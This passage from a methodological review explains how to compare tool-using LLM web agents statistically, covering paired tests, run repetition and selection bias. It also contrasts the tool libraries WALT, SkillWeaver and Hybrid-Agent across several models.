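But both arms ran on the same tasks. If the test happened to contain many hard tasks, both scores suffered, and much of that bad luck cancels when one subtracts them. A *paired comparison* takes advantage of this by working with the difference on each task. The difference $d_i$ is 1 if the agent solved task $i$ only with tools, −1 if it solved the task only without them, and 0 if both arms had the same result. Let $b$ be the number of tasks solved only with tools and $c$ the number solved only without. The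 gain $\Delta$ and the share $D$ of tasks on which the arms disagree are then

$$\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n} \qquad\qquad D = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

The square of $d_i$ is 1 wherever the arms disagree and 0 elsewhere, so its average is $D$. A variance is the average square minus the squared average, which gives

$$\text{SE}_\text{paired} = \sqrt{\frac{D - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

$\Delta^2$ is usually tiny, so the precision for a given number of tasks depends almost entirely on how often the two arms' results differ. If GPT-5-mini's results differed on 20% of the tasks, the standard error would be 2.9 points. If the two arms' results were independent, they would differ on about 48% of the tasks, and the standard error would be 4.5 points, the same as in the unpaired comparison.

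### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether a gain could be due to chance, using only the tasks on which the arms disagree. Suppose that tools make no difference to the chance of success. A task that only one arm solved is then equally likely to have gone either way, like a coin toss, so $b$ and $c$ should be about equal. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses the common version of the test:

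$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a *p-value* below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven if tools make no difference.

This version is an approximation, and it becomes unreliable when the arms disagree on fewer than about 25 tasks. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore uses the exact probabilities of coin tosses:

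$$p\text{-value} = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

If the arms disagree on five tasks and all five favour tools, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.06. So an experiment with five disagreements or fewer can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however many tasks it includes.

Comparing agents on the same tasks can lead to a different conclusion than comparing their overall rates. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports that 9.5% of o3's reports, 9.5% of Claude's and 21.4% of Gemini's were acceptable. On the 70 prompts for which all three agents had grades, the cases where only one agent in a pair produced an acceptable report were split evenly between the two, for every pair. The paired test therefore detected no difference, although Gemini's overall rate was more than twice the others'.

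### Does WALT show that stronger models gain more?

Prabhu and colleagues published success rates but didn't list which tasks each arm solved. To calculate a paired standard error, we therefore have to assume the share of tasks that one arm solved and the other did not, which we set at 20%.

Two measurements suggest that it is about right. In the runs by Ye and colleagues, GPT-5-mini solved 22% of the WebArena tasks in one or two of its three attempts. On each of those tasks, two of the three possible pairs of attempts disagree, so identical runs disagreed on about 15% of all tasks on average. The arms with and without added tools should disagree at least that often. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$, which would be 23% to 24% for these two models.

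| Assumed disagreement | Standard error of each gain | Standard error of the difference between the gains |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 20% | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 24% | 3.2 points | 4.5 points |

GPT-4.1's gain of 1.5 points, about 4 tasks, is half a standard error. GPT-5-mini's gain of 4.0 points, about 9 tasks, is 1.4 standard errors. If GPT-5-mini's two arms disagreed on 20% of tasks, they would differ on 47 tasks, split 28 to 19 in favour of tools, and McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.24. With the same 9-task gain, the p-value would fall below 0.05 only if the arms disagreed on 17 tasks or fewer, or 7%, which is about half the rate at which identical GPT-5-mini runs disagreed on WebArena.

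The claim that stronger models benefit more is about the difference between two gains, which is noisier still:

$$\text{SE}(\Delta_\text{strong} - \Delta_\text{weak}) = \sqrt{\text{SE}(\Delta_\text{strong})^2 + \text{SE}(\Delta_\text{weak})^2}$$

The observed difference is 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 4.1. The 95% interval runs from about −6 to +11 points, so the data are compatible with tools helping the weaker model considerably more. This standard error assumes the two gains are independent. If tools help both models on the same tasks, the correct standard error is smaller, and calculating it requires task-level results from all four arms.

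The result doesn't depend much on the assumed 20%. Even if tools had never made either model fail a task it had solved without them, the difference would be only 1.7 standard errors under the same formula. The order of the three models' gains adds little evidence. If tools helped all three equally, their gains would still line up with model strength by chance about one time in six.

Testing each model separately can easily mislead readers about which models benefit. Suppose that a strong model gains 6 points and a weak one 3, each with a standard error of 2.9. Only the strong model's gain passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, but that doesn't show that only strong models benefit, because the 3-point difference between the gains is smaller than its own standard error of 4.1.

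SkillWeaver's evidence is stronger on whether tools help, but hardly better on which model they help more. Each model's gain is about three standard errors, even with the unpaired formula, which usually overstates the uncertainty. With tools, the weaker model solved 1.54 times as many tasks as without them (108/70), and the stronger model 1.32 times as many (228/173). Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.17, with an unpaired 95% interval of roughly 0.84 to 1.63. The interval includes 1, which would mean equal relative gains, so this difference too could be chance. Chance may therefore be enough to explain the two papers' opposite conclusions about weak and strong models, without any appeal to tools, scaffolds or models.

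Choosing the best of several results makes chance variation more misleading, because the best result is usually due partly to luck. Nguyen tried three changes to a coding agent, each of which had beaten the unchanged agent by 1.0 to 6.2 points in a first test. On new tasks, with the criterion for success fixed in advance, the differences were −0.35, −0.39 and +4.10 points. None of the changes met the criterion, though the last came close.

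### More tasks or more runs

If an agent runs $K$ times on each task in each arm, the standard error of a gain becomes, following Miller,

$$\text{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}{K}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the run-to-run variances of the two arms, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true gain varies across tasks. Adding tasks reduces every term under the root, while adding runs per task reduces only the run-to-run terms.

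For WALT, assume again that the arms disagree on 20% of tasks and that identical runs disagree on 15%. The run-to-run variances then add up to 0.15, which leaves about 0.05 for $\omega^2$.

| Runs per task in each arm | Standard error of each gain | Standard error of the difference between the gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 3 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 2.4 points |
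| Unlimited | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |

Going from one run to three is worthwhile, but no number of runs on these 234 tasks would make a 2.5-point difference convincing. Running 2,340 different tasks once takes as much computing as running 234 tasks ten times, but it would reduce the standard error of each gain to 0.9 points instead of 1.7. An experiment with one run per task would need about 5,000 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.5 points between the gains, and VisualWebArena has 910. Writing thousands of good tasks is expensive, so repeated runs are often the only affordable improvement.

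If a user cares only about these 234 tasks, $\omega^2$ drops out because the results need not generalize to other tasks. Ten runs would then reduce the standard error of the difference to about 1.1 points, small enough to distinguish a 2.5-point difference from chance. Bjarnason and colleagues also treat the tasks as fixed. Using the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, they calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent and a 1-point improvement about 36. These numbers apply to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A claim about fixing software in general would also have to allow for the choice of tasks.

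The benefit of repeating runs depends on the agent. GPT-6 Astra got the same result in almost every attempt at the OSWorld tasks, and two of its runs would disagree on fewer than 2% of them. Its success rate of 87% still has a standard error of 4.7 points, because there are only 50 tasks. Run-to-run variation matters more in many other evaluations. Wang found that in paired comparisons of models, it usually exceeds the variation due to tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant at the 0.05 level. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and averaging over many answers as well reduces it to between 2 and 4.

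Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeating runs, because it doesn't make agents repeatable and can increase the variance between questions. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions for which a model's chances of answering correctly range evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong if its chance was below. In this example, the run-to-run variation disappears, but the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating runs cannot reduce it.

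All these formulas assume the tasks are independent. WebArena's are not, because on average three or four tasks share a template, and an agent that can fork one repository can probably fork another. *Clustered* standard errors allow for this by treating the template as the randomly sampled unit. If the differences $d_i$ within a template had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be about 1.5 times as large. On real benchmarks, Miller found factors between 1.1 and 3. SkillWeaver's gains of three standard errors could therefore be somewhat less certain than they look.

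### Comparing only the runs that used the tool

A paired experiment with enough tasks gives a sound estimate of the effect of giving an agent access to tools. Researchers often want to learn more from the same data. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a critical review of experiments on tools and skills, shows how this further analysis can go wrong.

An agent with tools may not call them on every task. Comparing each run where it called a tool with a run without tools on the same task doesn't isolate the effect of the tool. This is still fairer than comparing the tasks where the agent called a tool with the tasks where it didn't, because those two groups may differ in difficulty.

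Zhang demonstrates this with coin tosses. Suppose that a module, meaning any added component such as a tool library, is useless, so every task is a fair coin toss with or without it. When the module is available, the agent happens to call it in exactly the runs that succeed. The analyst selects the tasks with a call, where the success rate with the module is 100% by construction. The runs without the module on those same tasks are independent coin tosses, so 50% of them succeed. The module seems to raise the success rate by 50 percentage points, although its true effect is zero.

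The pairing removed the differences between tasks, but the selection also picked out lucky runs. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ be the results with and without the module, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ the corresponding chances of success on a task, and $R = 1$ a run in which the agent called it. Zhang splits the selected comparison into three terms:

$$\text{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid R=1] = \text{E}[\mu_1 - \mu_0 \mid R=1] + \text{E}[Y_1 - \mu_1 \mid R=1] - \text{E}[Y_0 - \mu_0 \mid R=1]$$

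On the right-hand side, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ is the true effect of having the module available. $Y_1 - \mu_1$ is the luck of the run with the module, and $Y_0 - \mu_0$ is the luck of the run without it. In the coin example these terms are 0, 0.5 and 0. If both arms used the same coin, both luck terms would be 0.5 and cancel out. Real experiments sometimes give both arms the same random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices. But the two prompts differ, so nobody knows how much luck the runs share.

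The error can also go the other way and make a useful tool look harmful. Agents may use a tool when they are already in trouble, for example after browsing ten pages of boats without finding a blue kayak, so the selected runs are unlucky ones. Zhang discusses a study of 17 models in which tasks where the agent retrieved a skill had a higher success rate than tasks where it didn't. On the tasks with retrieval, however, some models did worse than in their own paired runs without skills. The researchers warned that their paired figure was not an unbiased causal effect.

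Even a comparison free of such luck would measure the effect of having the module available, which can differ from the effect of calling it. For example, listing the tools in the prompt might remind an agent that a site can sort by price, and the agent might then do so by hand without calling the module. To measure the effect of a call, an experimenter has to save the state of the run at the moment of decision, make the call in one copy, block it in the other, and let both continue under the same rules.

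### Counting the tasks that a tool harms

Chance alone would produce some of the $c$ tasks that the agent solved only without tools, so $c$ is not a count of the tasks that tools harmed. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving each task both with and without tools, independent runs will, on average, show a loss on 25% of the tasks and an improvement on another 25%.

Repeating the runs doesn't solve the problem. In another of Zhang's examples, the module again has no effect, and each arm runs three times per task with a 50% chance of success on each run. The analyst counts a task as harmed if the arm with the module has fewer successes. There are 64 equally likely combinations of outcomes, and the two arms tie in 20 of them. By symmetry, the module arm does worse in half of the other 44, so about 34% of tasks look harmed when none is. Adding more tasks makes this estimate more precise but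 doesn't move it closer to the true value of zero.

In the WALT example, such a count would mean little. Under the assumed 20% disagreement, GPT-5-mini would have solved 19 tasks without tools but failed them with tools. Two runs of an identical setup that disagreed on 15% of the 234 tasks would produce about 17 or 18 such losses by chance.

Zhang suggests calculating a confidence interval for the effect of tools on each task, then reporting the share of tasks where tools almost certainly lower the chance of success and the share where they might. This requires many runs per task, and none of the studies in the review did it. Gains and losses are still worth reporting separately because McNemar's test needs both. These counts show how often results changed, but not how many tasks have a lower chance of success with tools.

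### Which question a comparison answers

Even without these errors, two sound experiments on tools can answer different questions. Zhang distinguishes three kinds of comparison that papers often discuss together.

Deciding whether to switch a module on requires comparing the agent's results with and without it on all tasks, including those where the agent doesn't use it. WALT's 4.0-point gain for GPT-5-mini is an estimate from this kind of comparison. The estimate includes every consequence of adding the tools, such as a longer prompt and the computing time the tools use.

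In a *component swap*, researchers replace one part of an agent with another to see which works better. GPT-5-mini's further gain of 4.5 points with WALT's human-demonstrated tools came from such a swap. A gain from a swap doesn't show that either version is better than nothing. If agents solve 50% of tasks without a search tool, 40% with a poor one and 46% with an improved one, the improvement adds 6 points, but the agents still do best without the tool. Conversely, a module can be very useful even if replacing one of its parts makes no difference.

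Someone with a fixed budget has to choose between a module and other uses of the same money, such as more steps. Hajimiri and colleagues found that a plain web agent with 15 steps matched or beat agents with 10 steps plus a memory or skill module, usually at a similar or lower cost. This doesn't contradict studies in which such modules help at an equal number of steps, because a module can improve an agent but help no more than another use of the same money would.

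Zhang makes the question explicit by borrowing a guideline from clinical trials, where the same confusion arises over patients who stop taking a drug. The guideline requires researchers to state the population, the treatments, the outcome, how they summarise it, and how they handle events that interrupt the treatment. For agents, such events include never calling the tool, running out of steps and crashing.

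The rule for scoring events such as browser crashes can decide the result. Suppose an agent solves 47 of 100 tasks without tools. With tools, it solves 45, and the browser crashes on 10 others. If the evaluator counts crashes as failures, tools lower the success rate by 2 percentage points. If the evaluator drops the crashed runs, the agent has solved 45 of 90 tasks, or 50%, and tools appear to raise the rate by 3 points.

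## What differs between one tool source and another

Even with enough tasks and repeated runs, an experiment on web tools measures the effect of only one tool library, and two libraries for the same website can have very little in common. Lou and colleagues compared three libraries that work on the WebArena sites, those of SkillWeaver, WALT and Hybrid-Agent. Hybrid-Agent is a framework whose tools are interfaces that human developers wrote.

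### Three libraries for the same websites

| | Hybrid-Agent | SkillWeaver | WALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of tools per site | 437 | 88 | 8 |
| Maker | Human developers | GPT-4o, with o3-mini | Probably GPT-5-mini |
| What a call does | Sends a request to the site's server | Runs Python code that operates the page | Changes the web address, or replays clicks and typing |
| How it finds page elements | Doesn't need to | Mostly by role and name, such as the button called "Ship" | Tries several stored descriptions of the element in turn |

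Hybrid-Agent's tools are the sites' own programming interfaces (APIs), which let software read or change a site's data without opening a page. The agent gets the documentation, such as instructions for listing the people who have asked to join a GitLab project, and writes each request itself. A new page layout can't break these tools, because the agent doesn't have to find anything on the page. But it has to pick the right document out of hundreds and get details right, such as GitLab's use of the number 30 for the Developer role. Where a site has no interface for a job, the agent has to use the browser.

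SkillWeaver's functions operate the page as a user would. One of them, `extract_product_data`, opens the product list in the shop's administration pages and copies the table row by row, taking the seventh cell as the price and the eighth as the quantity. If someone added a column on the left, the function would return wrong prices without an error message. It also reads only one page of the table, so it may miss products. Other functions look for elements by role and name, which fails when several elements match, as with the "Search" button on Drugs.com. SkillWeaver's prompt includes an instruction to give the element's full path in the page outline, but Lou and colleagues found that many references were still ambiguous.

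One of WALT's tools sorts search results by replacing two parts of the current web address, the field to sort by and the direction. On the Classifieds site it can put the cheapest kayak first without opening a menu, but it is only useful on a page of search results. WALT's tools that click look for the element by its place in the page's code, then by an alternative path, and finally by a fingerprint saved during the demonstration. If a script still fails, WALT can start a fresh agent to finish the job. WALT has so few tools that some jobs have none. Prabhu and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to find the most expensive boat pictured on water, give it five stars and leave a comment. It found expensive boats but couldn't reliably submit the rating.

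### Complexity and coverage

Lou and colleagues sorted the tools by complexity. A low-complexity tool takes fewer than about five steps, such as opening the orders page. A medium-complexity tool does a focused job, such as searching for a product. A high-complexity tool typically takes more than eight steps or contains loops and conditions, such as searching for a product and then marking it as on sale. SkillWeaver has a much larger share of high-complexity tools than WALT or Hybrid-Agent, which fits its emphasis on shortcuts that replace many clicks. The researchers graded the SkillWeaver and WALT tools with GPT-4.1 but graded Hybrid-Agent's with fixed rules based on request type, number of inputs and keywords, so the comparison between SkillWeaver and WALT is more reliable than comparisons with Hybrid-Agent.

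On WebArena, agents never called a large portion of SkillWeaver's tools. Lou and colleagues attribute this to the tools being too specific to one job. That is plausible, but non-use alone is weak evidence of bad design. Many of Hybrid-Agent's 437 tools must have gone unused too, since WebArena has about 150 single-site tasks per site, and an agent would need about three new tools on every task to use them all.

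The libraries also differ in how often agents turned to them:

| Different tools called on a task | WALT: share of tasks, success | SkillWeaver: share of tasks, success | Hybrid-Agent: share of tasks, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45%, 56.3% | 21%, 42.1% | 11%, 39.0% |
| One | 37%, 43.6% | 54%, 39.2% | 37%, 50.3% |
| Two or more | 18%, 32.1% | 25%, 27.5% | 52%, 41.2% |

In the WALT column, success falls from 56.3% to 32.1% as the agent calls more tools, but differences in task difficulty could explain the drop. The agent chose how many tools to call on each task, and tasks that need several are probably longer and harder, with or without tools. For the same reason, the Hybrid-Agent column doesn't establish that calling one tool helps and calling several helps less.

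Lou and colleagues also compare the bottom row across frameworks and conclude that Hybrid-Agent's tools combine better, because its 41.2% is well above the other frameworks' 32.1% and 27.5%. This comparison has the same problem. Hybrid-Agent's bottom row contains 396 tasks and WALT's only 140, so Hybrid-Agent's row may include more of the easy ones.

Hybrid-Agent's agent called a tool on 89% of tasks and WALT's on 55%, which suggests that Hybrid-Agent's human-made library covers more of what the tasks require. Lou and colleagues conclude that broad coverage with small, combinable tools matters more than the number of tools or how much each one does. But frequent use doesn't guarantee a benefit. SkillWeaver's agent called tools on 79% of tasks, yet its library gave most models little or no benefit, while Hybrid-Agent's improved all five models tested.

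### Tokens and steps

In Lou and colleagues' runs, tools generally increased the number of tokens in all three frameworks, even though one call replaces many clicks. The increase was by far the largest in Hybrid-Agent. The size of the library matters because tool descriptions add tokens to the prompt. If each description takes about 50 tokens, listing 8 tools adds 400 tokens, while listing 437 adds almost 22,000. A framework with a large library can have the agent search for tools instead of listing them all, but searching also takes tokens and steps.

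Only WALT's agent needed fewer steps with tools. SkillWeaver's needed about as many as before, because it saved steps on some tasks but used them to recover from wrong calls on others. Hybrid-Agent's needed more. Testing only WALT would therefore lead a researcher to the opposite conclusion about whether tools save steps from testing only Hybrid-Agent. The library that raised success most consistently also required the most steps, so a step count can't substitute for a success rate.

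How much an agent benefits from screenshots may also depend on the tool library. On the shop administration pages, adding screenshots to Hybrid-Agent raised success by 7.1 points without tools but only 2.2 points with them. In WALT, removing screenshots on the same pages lowered success by 6.0 points without tools and 7.1 points with them. These differences amount to a few tasks out of 182, so they are only suggestive.

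### The same procedures as written skills

An agent that calls a tool can't see or change the steps inside it. To test whether this matters, Lou and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite SkillWeaver's functions as skills. For example, the function `process_order_to_shipped` became five written steps: open the list of orders, find the order, create an invoice, return to the order, and create a shipment. The skill also lists conditions, such as the order being ready for invoicing and shipping. If the order already has an invoice, an agent following the text can skip the invoice step, whereas the function would look for an "Invoice" button that may no longer be there.

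GPT-5 did better with the skills than with neither skills nor functions, and slightly worse with the functions. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, didn't benefit from the skills in the same way. Lou and colleagues suggest that a weak model can struggle to decide which instructions apply and how, and may do better with a function it can simply run.

If that is right, the same library favours weak models when written as code and strong models when written as text. A study that tested only one version would give a misleading answer about which models benefit from SkillWeaver's procedures. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of format, because GPT-4.1 also left out the unreliable element references and could spell out conditions that were implicit in the code. It would help to measure how much GPT-5 gains from functions with those faults repaired.

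### Human-made tools in the original studies

The original papers on WALT and SkillWeaver each compare tool sources. In the WALT comparison, hand-demonstrated tools scored 66.0% and discovered tools scored 61.5%. Prabhu and colleagues write that WALT recovers most of the hand-demonstrated performance, but they compare the 66.0% with 64.1%, the full system's score with its page reader and answer checker switched on. This makes the gap look like 1.9 points instead of 4.5.

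Even the larger gap is about ten tasks, or roughly 1.5 standard errors if the arms disagreed on 20% of tasks, so it could be chance. The hand-demonstrated tools also took more steps on average, 7.4 versus 6.5. Because people chose what to demonstrate, any real advantage could come from better demonstrations or from a better choice of functions.

Zheng and colleagues gave their agent human-made interfaces in place of SkillWeaver's functions and compared the results by site. On the forum, which offers few interfaces, and the shop, which offers a moderate number, SkillWeaver's functions did about as well. On GitLab and the map, which both have extensive interfaces, they did worse. Scores that Prabhu and colleagues collected from the separate SkillWeaver and Hybrid-Agent papers show much the same pattern:

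| Site | SkillWeaver | Hybrid-Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | 50.0% | 51.9% | 1.9 points |
| Shop | 27.2% | 25.7% | −1.5 points |
| Map | 33.9% | 45.9% | 12.0 points |
| GitLab | 22.2% | 44.4% | 22.2 points |

The two agents differed in more than their tools, so we can infer little from the size of these differences, but their direction agrees with the fairer comparison. Someone who tested only the forum would have concluded that a language model can write tools as good as human ones, and someone who tested only GitLab would have concluded the opposite. "Human-made" is therefore also too broad a category. GitLab's interfaces are good because GitLab is a product for programmers, and many websites have no comparable interfaces.

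### What calling a tool costs

Experiments outside the web can separate parts of a tool's effect that are hard to separate in a browser. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tested three models on school maths problems with a calculator, and on questions that combine facts from several passages with tools for searching and reading the text. They ran four versions of each agent:

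1. The model reasons in ordinary text, without tools.
2. The prompt imposes the format of a tool-using agent, but there are no tools.
3. The model can call tools, but they return a dummy result.
4. The tools work.

The differences between successive versions add up to the total effect:

$$p_4 - p_1 = \underbrace{(p_2 - p_1)}_{\text{format}} + \underbrace{(p_3 - p_2)}_{\text{calling procedure}} + \underbrace{(p_4 - p_3)}_{\text{working tools}}$$

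| Task and model | No tools | Format | Calling procedure | Working tools | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | 85.4% | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | 52.1% |
| Maths, Qwen3-32B | 91.4% | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | 75.8% |
| Maths, GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7% | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | 76.6% |
| Questions, Qwen3-4B | 74.8% | −3.9 | −14.2 | +15.6 | 72.3% |
| Questions, Qwen3-32B | 84.2% | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | 83.0% |
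| Questions, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.1% | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.6 | 86.4% |

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues call the loss a "tool-use tax". A researcher who tested only the calculator would have concluded that tools seriously harm performance, especially for the weakest model, while one who tested only the search tools would have concluded that tools make little difference. The choice of baseline matters just as much, because the calculator looks very useful compared with a dummy calculator but harmful compared with no calculator.

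A model that asks for 17 × 24 and gets back a useless dummy result may be confused by it, so the "calling procedure" column probably includes some of that effect. Comparing version 2 directly with version 4 avoids this problem. In that comparison, adding working tools lowers scores on the maths problems by 32.8 points for Qwen3-4B, 10.2 for GPT-4.1-mini and only 2.8 for Qwen3-32B. Most of Qwen3-32B's loss came from the prompt format.

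Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' results suggest that the tax appears even without distracting text in the input, although they present it as a problem that appears when such text is there. They added distractions to most of the problems, but on the original maths problems the full agents still trailed plain reasoning by 16 to 40 points, slightly more than they did overall.

More likely, the result was poor because these models didn't need a calculator. Among the maths problems that an agent solved with the working calculator but not with the dummy one, the same model solved 90% to 95% by plain reasoning. Similarly, an agent can often do a web tool's job by clicking, so the tool helps only if its advantage over clicking outweighs the drawbacks of a longer prompt and the occasional wrong call.

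### Tools that return wrong information

An agent gets an error when a tool crashes, but no warning when a tool reads the wrong column of a table. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), Zhang, Wan and colleagues kept the agent's prompt, actions and step limit the same and changed only whether the tools returned faithful evidence, misleading evidence or none. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

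| Model | No evidence | Faithful evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 39.1 (+36.2) | 0.1 (−2.8) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4 | 42.1 (+30.7) | 0.3 (−11.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.3 | 44.8 (+22.5) | 4.7 (−17.6) |
| GPT-4o | 52.7 | 65.8 (+13.1) | 2.8 (−49.9) |

The models that did worst on their own gained the most from a reliable tool source, while GPT-4o, which did best on its own, lost the most with an unreliable one. A study that used only one source would have found only one of these patterns. GPT-4o's larger loss is partly arithmetic, because misleading evidence brought every model's score close to zero and GPT-4o had started with the highest score.

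The paper's title suggests that agents believe whatever their tools return, but that may be only part of the explanation. When the evidence was misleading, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 allowed steps, so it may often have kept searching until it ran out. Requiring an answer on the last step might have made some of those runs succeed.

The misleading condition was also extreme, since every search returned the wrong passage. When only the first search was misleading, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, well above its 22.3 without evidence. When all the evidence was wrong but on the right topic, it scored 9.5. A web library with a few faulty functions is probably closer to the first case, if the agent has another way to get the information.

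In a smaller test on 100 maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% with a working calculator, 52% when the calculator returned nothing useful and 14% when its results were wrong by about 10%. The 31-point gain from 52% to 83% may overstate the calculator's benefit, because the model scored 52% inside a tool-using loop. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that models in such a loop with dummy tools can do far worse than with plain reasoning. Without a run outside the loop, the test can't show how much of the gain only makes up for accuracy lost by using the loop.

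### Tools that don't fit the task

Scientific agents depend on specialised tools, and early tests of them used few tasks. According to *ChemToolAgent* (2024), the evaluations of two chemistry agents, ChemCrow and Coscientist, used 14 and six tasks respectively. *Task Alignment Outweighs Framework Choice in Scientific LLM Agents* (2025) introduced Corral, a larger testing framework with four environments covering molecular dynamics, machine learning, catalysis and spectroscopy. The paper compared two ways of running an agent. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as one stream of text, while in structured tool calling it submits each call in a fixed format. The choice of method made little difference to the results, which depended on how well the available tools matched the task.

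Corral measured the match between task and tools by embedding similarity. A program turns the descriptions of both into lists of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. This measure is convenient but risky, because a tool's description can fit the task even when the tool is useless for it. *GRETEL* (2025) gives the example of a weather function that requires a postcode when the user has named only a city. The call fails even though the descriptions match almost perfectly.

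If Corral's finding is right, someone who tested an agent in only one environment would conclude that tools make agents good at science if the tools were well matched, and that they don't if the tools were poorly matched. But the environments also differ in difficulty, so a correlation across four of them can't establish that better-matched tools cause more success.

The later version of the project is much larger but doesn't settle this. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 runs in eight domains, with three models and the same two ways of running them. In its statistical model, differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, the environment and breadth of the task for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5%, and the level of detail in the tool descriptions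 for 0.1%. Such shares depend on what the experimenters varied, so two similar scaffolds will always account for little of the variation, and a tool source that never changes within an environment can't account for any.

*MDGYM* (2026) supports the finding about scaffolds. It tested each of eight models in each of three frameworks on 50 molecular simulation problems. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 solved 10% to 16% of the problems in every framework, and two small open models solved none in any. With success rates this low, though, a framework could show an advantage of only a few problems.

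*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review, cites a chemistry agent that reached 81.1% accuracy, against 51.4% for agents without its additions. According to the review, such a gain can be credited to the framework only if the agents compared use the same model, control software, tools and tasks. Corral keeps the tools fixed when it compares models and scaffolds, but not when it compares easy and hard tasks. In its microscope environment, the agent loses an image-optimising tool as the tasks become harder. A lower score could therefore come from the harder task or the missing tool, and only running the hard task with the tool restored would distinguish the two.

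## A controlled study across three frameworks and five models

A test of one tool library can't show how another would perform, so in April 2026 Lou and colleagues from Microsoft Research and Pennsylvania State University tested WALT, SkillWeaver and Hybrid-Agent with the same five models on largely the same tasks.

### The design

The five models are GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano from OpenAI, Grok-4.1-Fast-Reasoning from xAI, and Mistral-Large-3.1 from Mistral AI. Each model ran in all three frameworks, with and without tools, on WebArena's single-site tasks and on VisualWebArena, which gives 60 average scores. SkillWeaver's claim about weaker models was based on four such scores, and WALT's claim about stronger models was based on six.

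Every gain is the difference between two arms in the same framework. For example, GPT-5-mini with WALT's tools is measured against GPT-5-mini in WALT's scaffold without them, so both arms have the same page format and step limit.

The researchers first checked that WALT and SkillWeaver performed as published. They had to repair WALT's code because logins failed, some tools contained hard-coded web addresses and some VisualWebArena images were missing. They then ran WALT with its original models, GPT-5 for planning and GPT-5-mini for browser actions, and SkillWeaver with GPT-4o. They say both sets of results were similar to the published ones but give no figures. They report no such check for Hybrid-Agent. Because it reads only text, they added the task images to its prompt for VisualWebArena. They also shortened the page text where it was too long.

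In the main experiment, the agents used the tools that the original teams had released, and in WALT a single model did both the planning and the browsing. With GPT-5 in both roles, WALT's agent scored 63.7%, 53.4% and 38.6% on the three VisualWebArena sites, compared with the 64.1%, 53.4% and 39.0% that Prabhu and colleagues had published.

The number of tasks differs slightly between frameworks. The study's breakdown of tool use on WebArena covers 788 tasks for WALT, 761 for SkillWeaver and 764 for Hybrid-Agent, but WALT's success rates by site are consistent with a total of 793. WALT's runs may have included some of the 48 multi-site tasks that the study's design excludes. The gains are still valid as long as both arms in a framework used the same tasks.

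### Who gained from which tools

Here are the average success rates on WebArena, with the gain in percentage points:

| Model | WALT | SkillWeaver | Hybrid-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9% → 50.9% (−2.0) | 39.2% → 37.4% (−1.8) | 36.5% → 49.9% (+13.4) |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.2% → 46.0% (−0.2) | 26.0% → 27.3% (+1.3) | 19.3% → 38.9% (+19.6) |
| Grok-4.1 | 44.5% → 46.6% (+2.1) | 32.8% → 30.4% (−2.4) | 26.2% → 42.7% (+16.5) |
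| Mistral-Large-3.1 | 35.3% → 40.2% (+4.9) | 23.6% → 22.9% (−0.7) | 16.6% → 31.2% (+14.6) |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4% → 28.6% (+4.2) | 11.0% → 13.1% (+2.1) | 10.1% → 22.5% (+12.4) |

And on VisualWebArena, where Hybrid-Agent has no results for the Classifieds site:

| Model | WALT | SkillWeaver | Hybrid-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.8% → 51.9% (−0.9) | 37.9% → 34.4% (−3.5) | 32.0% → 35.4% (+3.4) |
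| GPT-5-mini | 46.0% → 47.6% (+1.6) | 25.9% → 24.3% (−1.6) | 16.0% → 24.2% (+8.2) |
| Grok-4.1 | 43.9% → 44.7% (+0.8) | 33.2% → 29.6% (−3.6) | 25.5% → 29.5% (+4.0) |
| Mistral-Large-3.1 | 38.5% → 41.0% (+2.5) | 22.3% → 20.6% (−1.7) | 11.7% → 17.6% (+5.9) |
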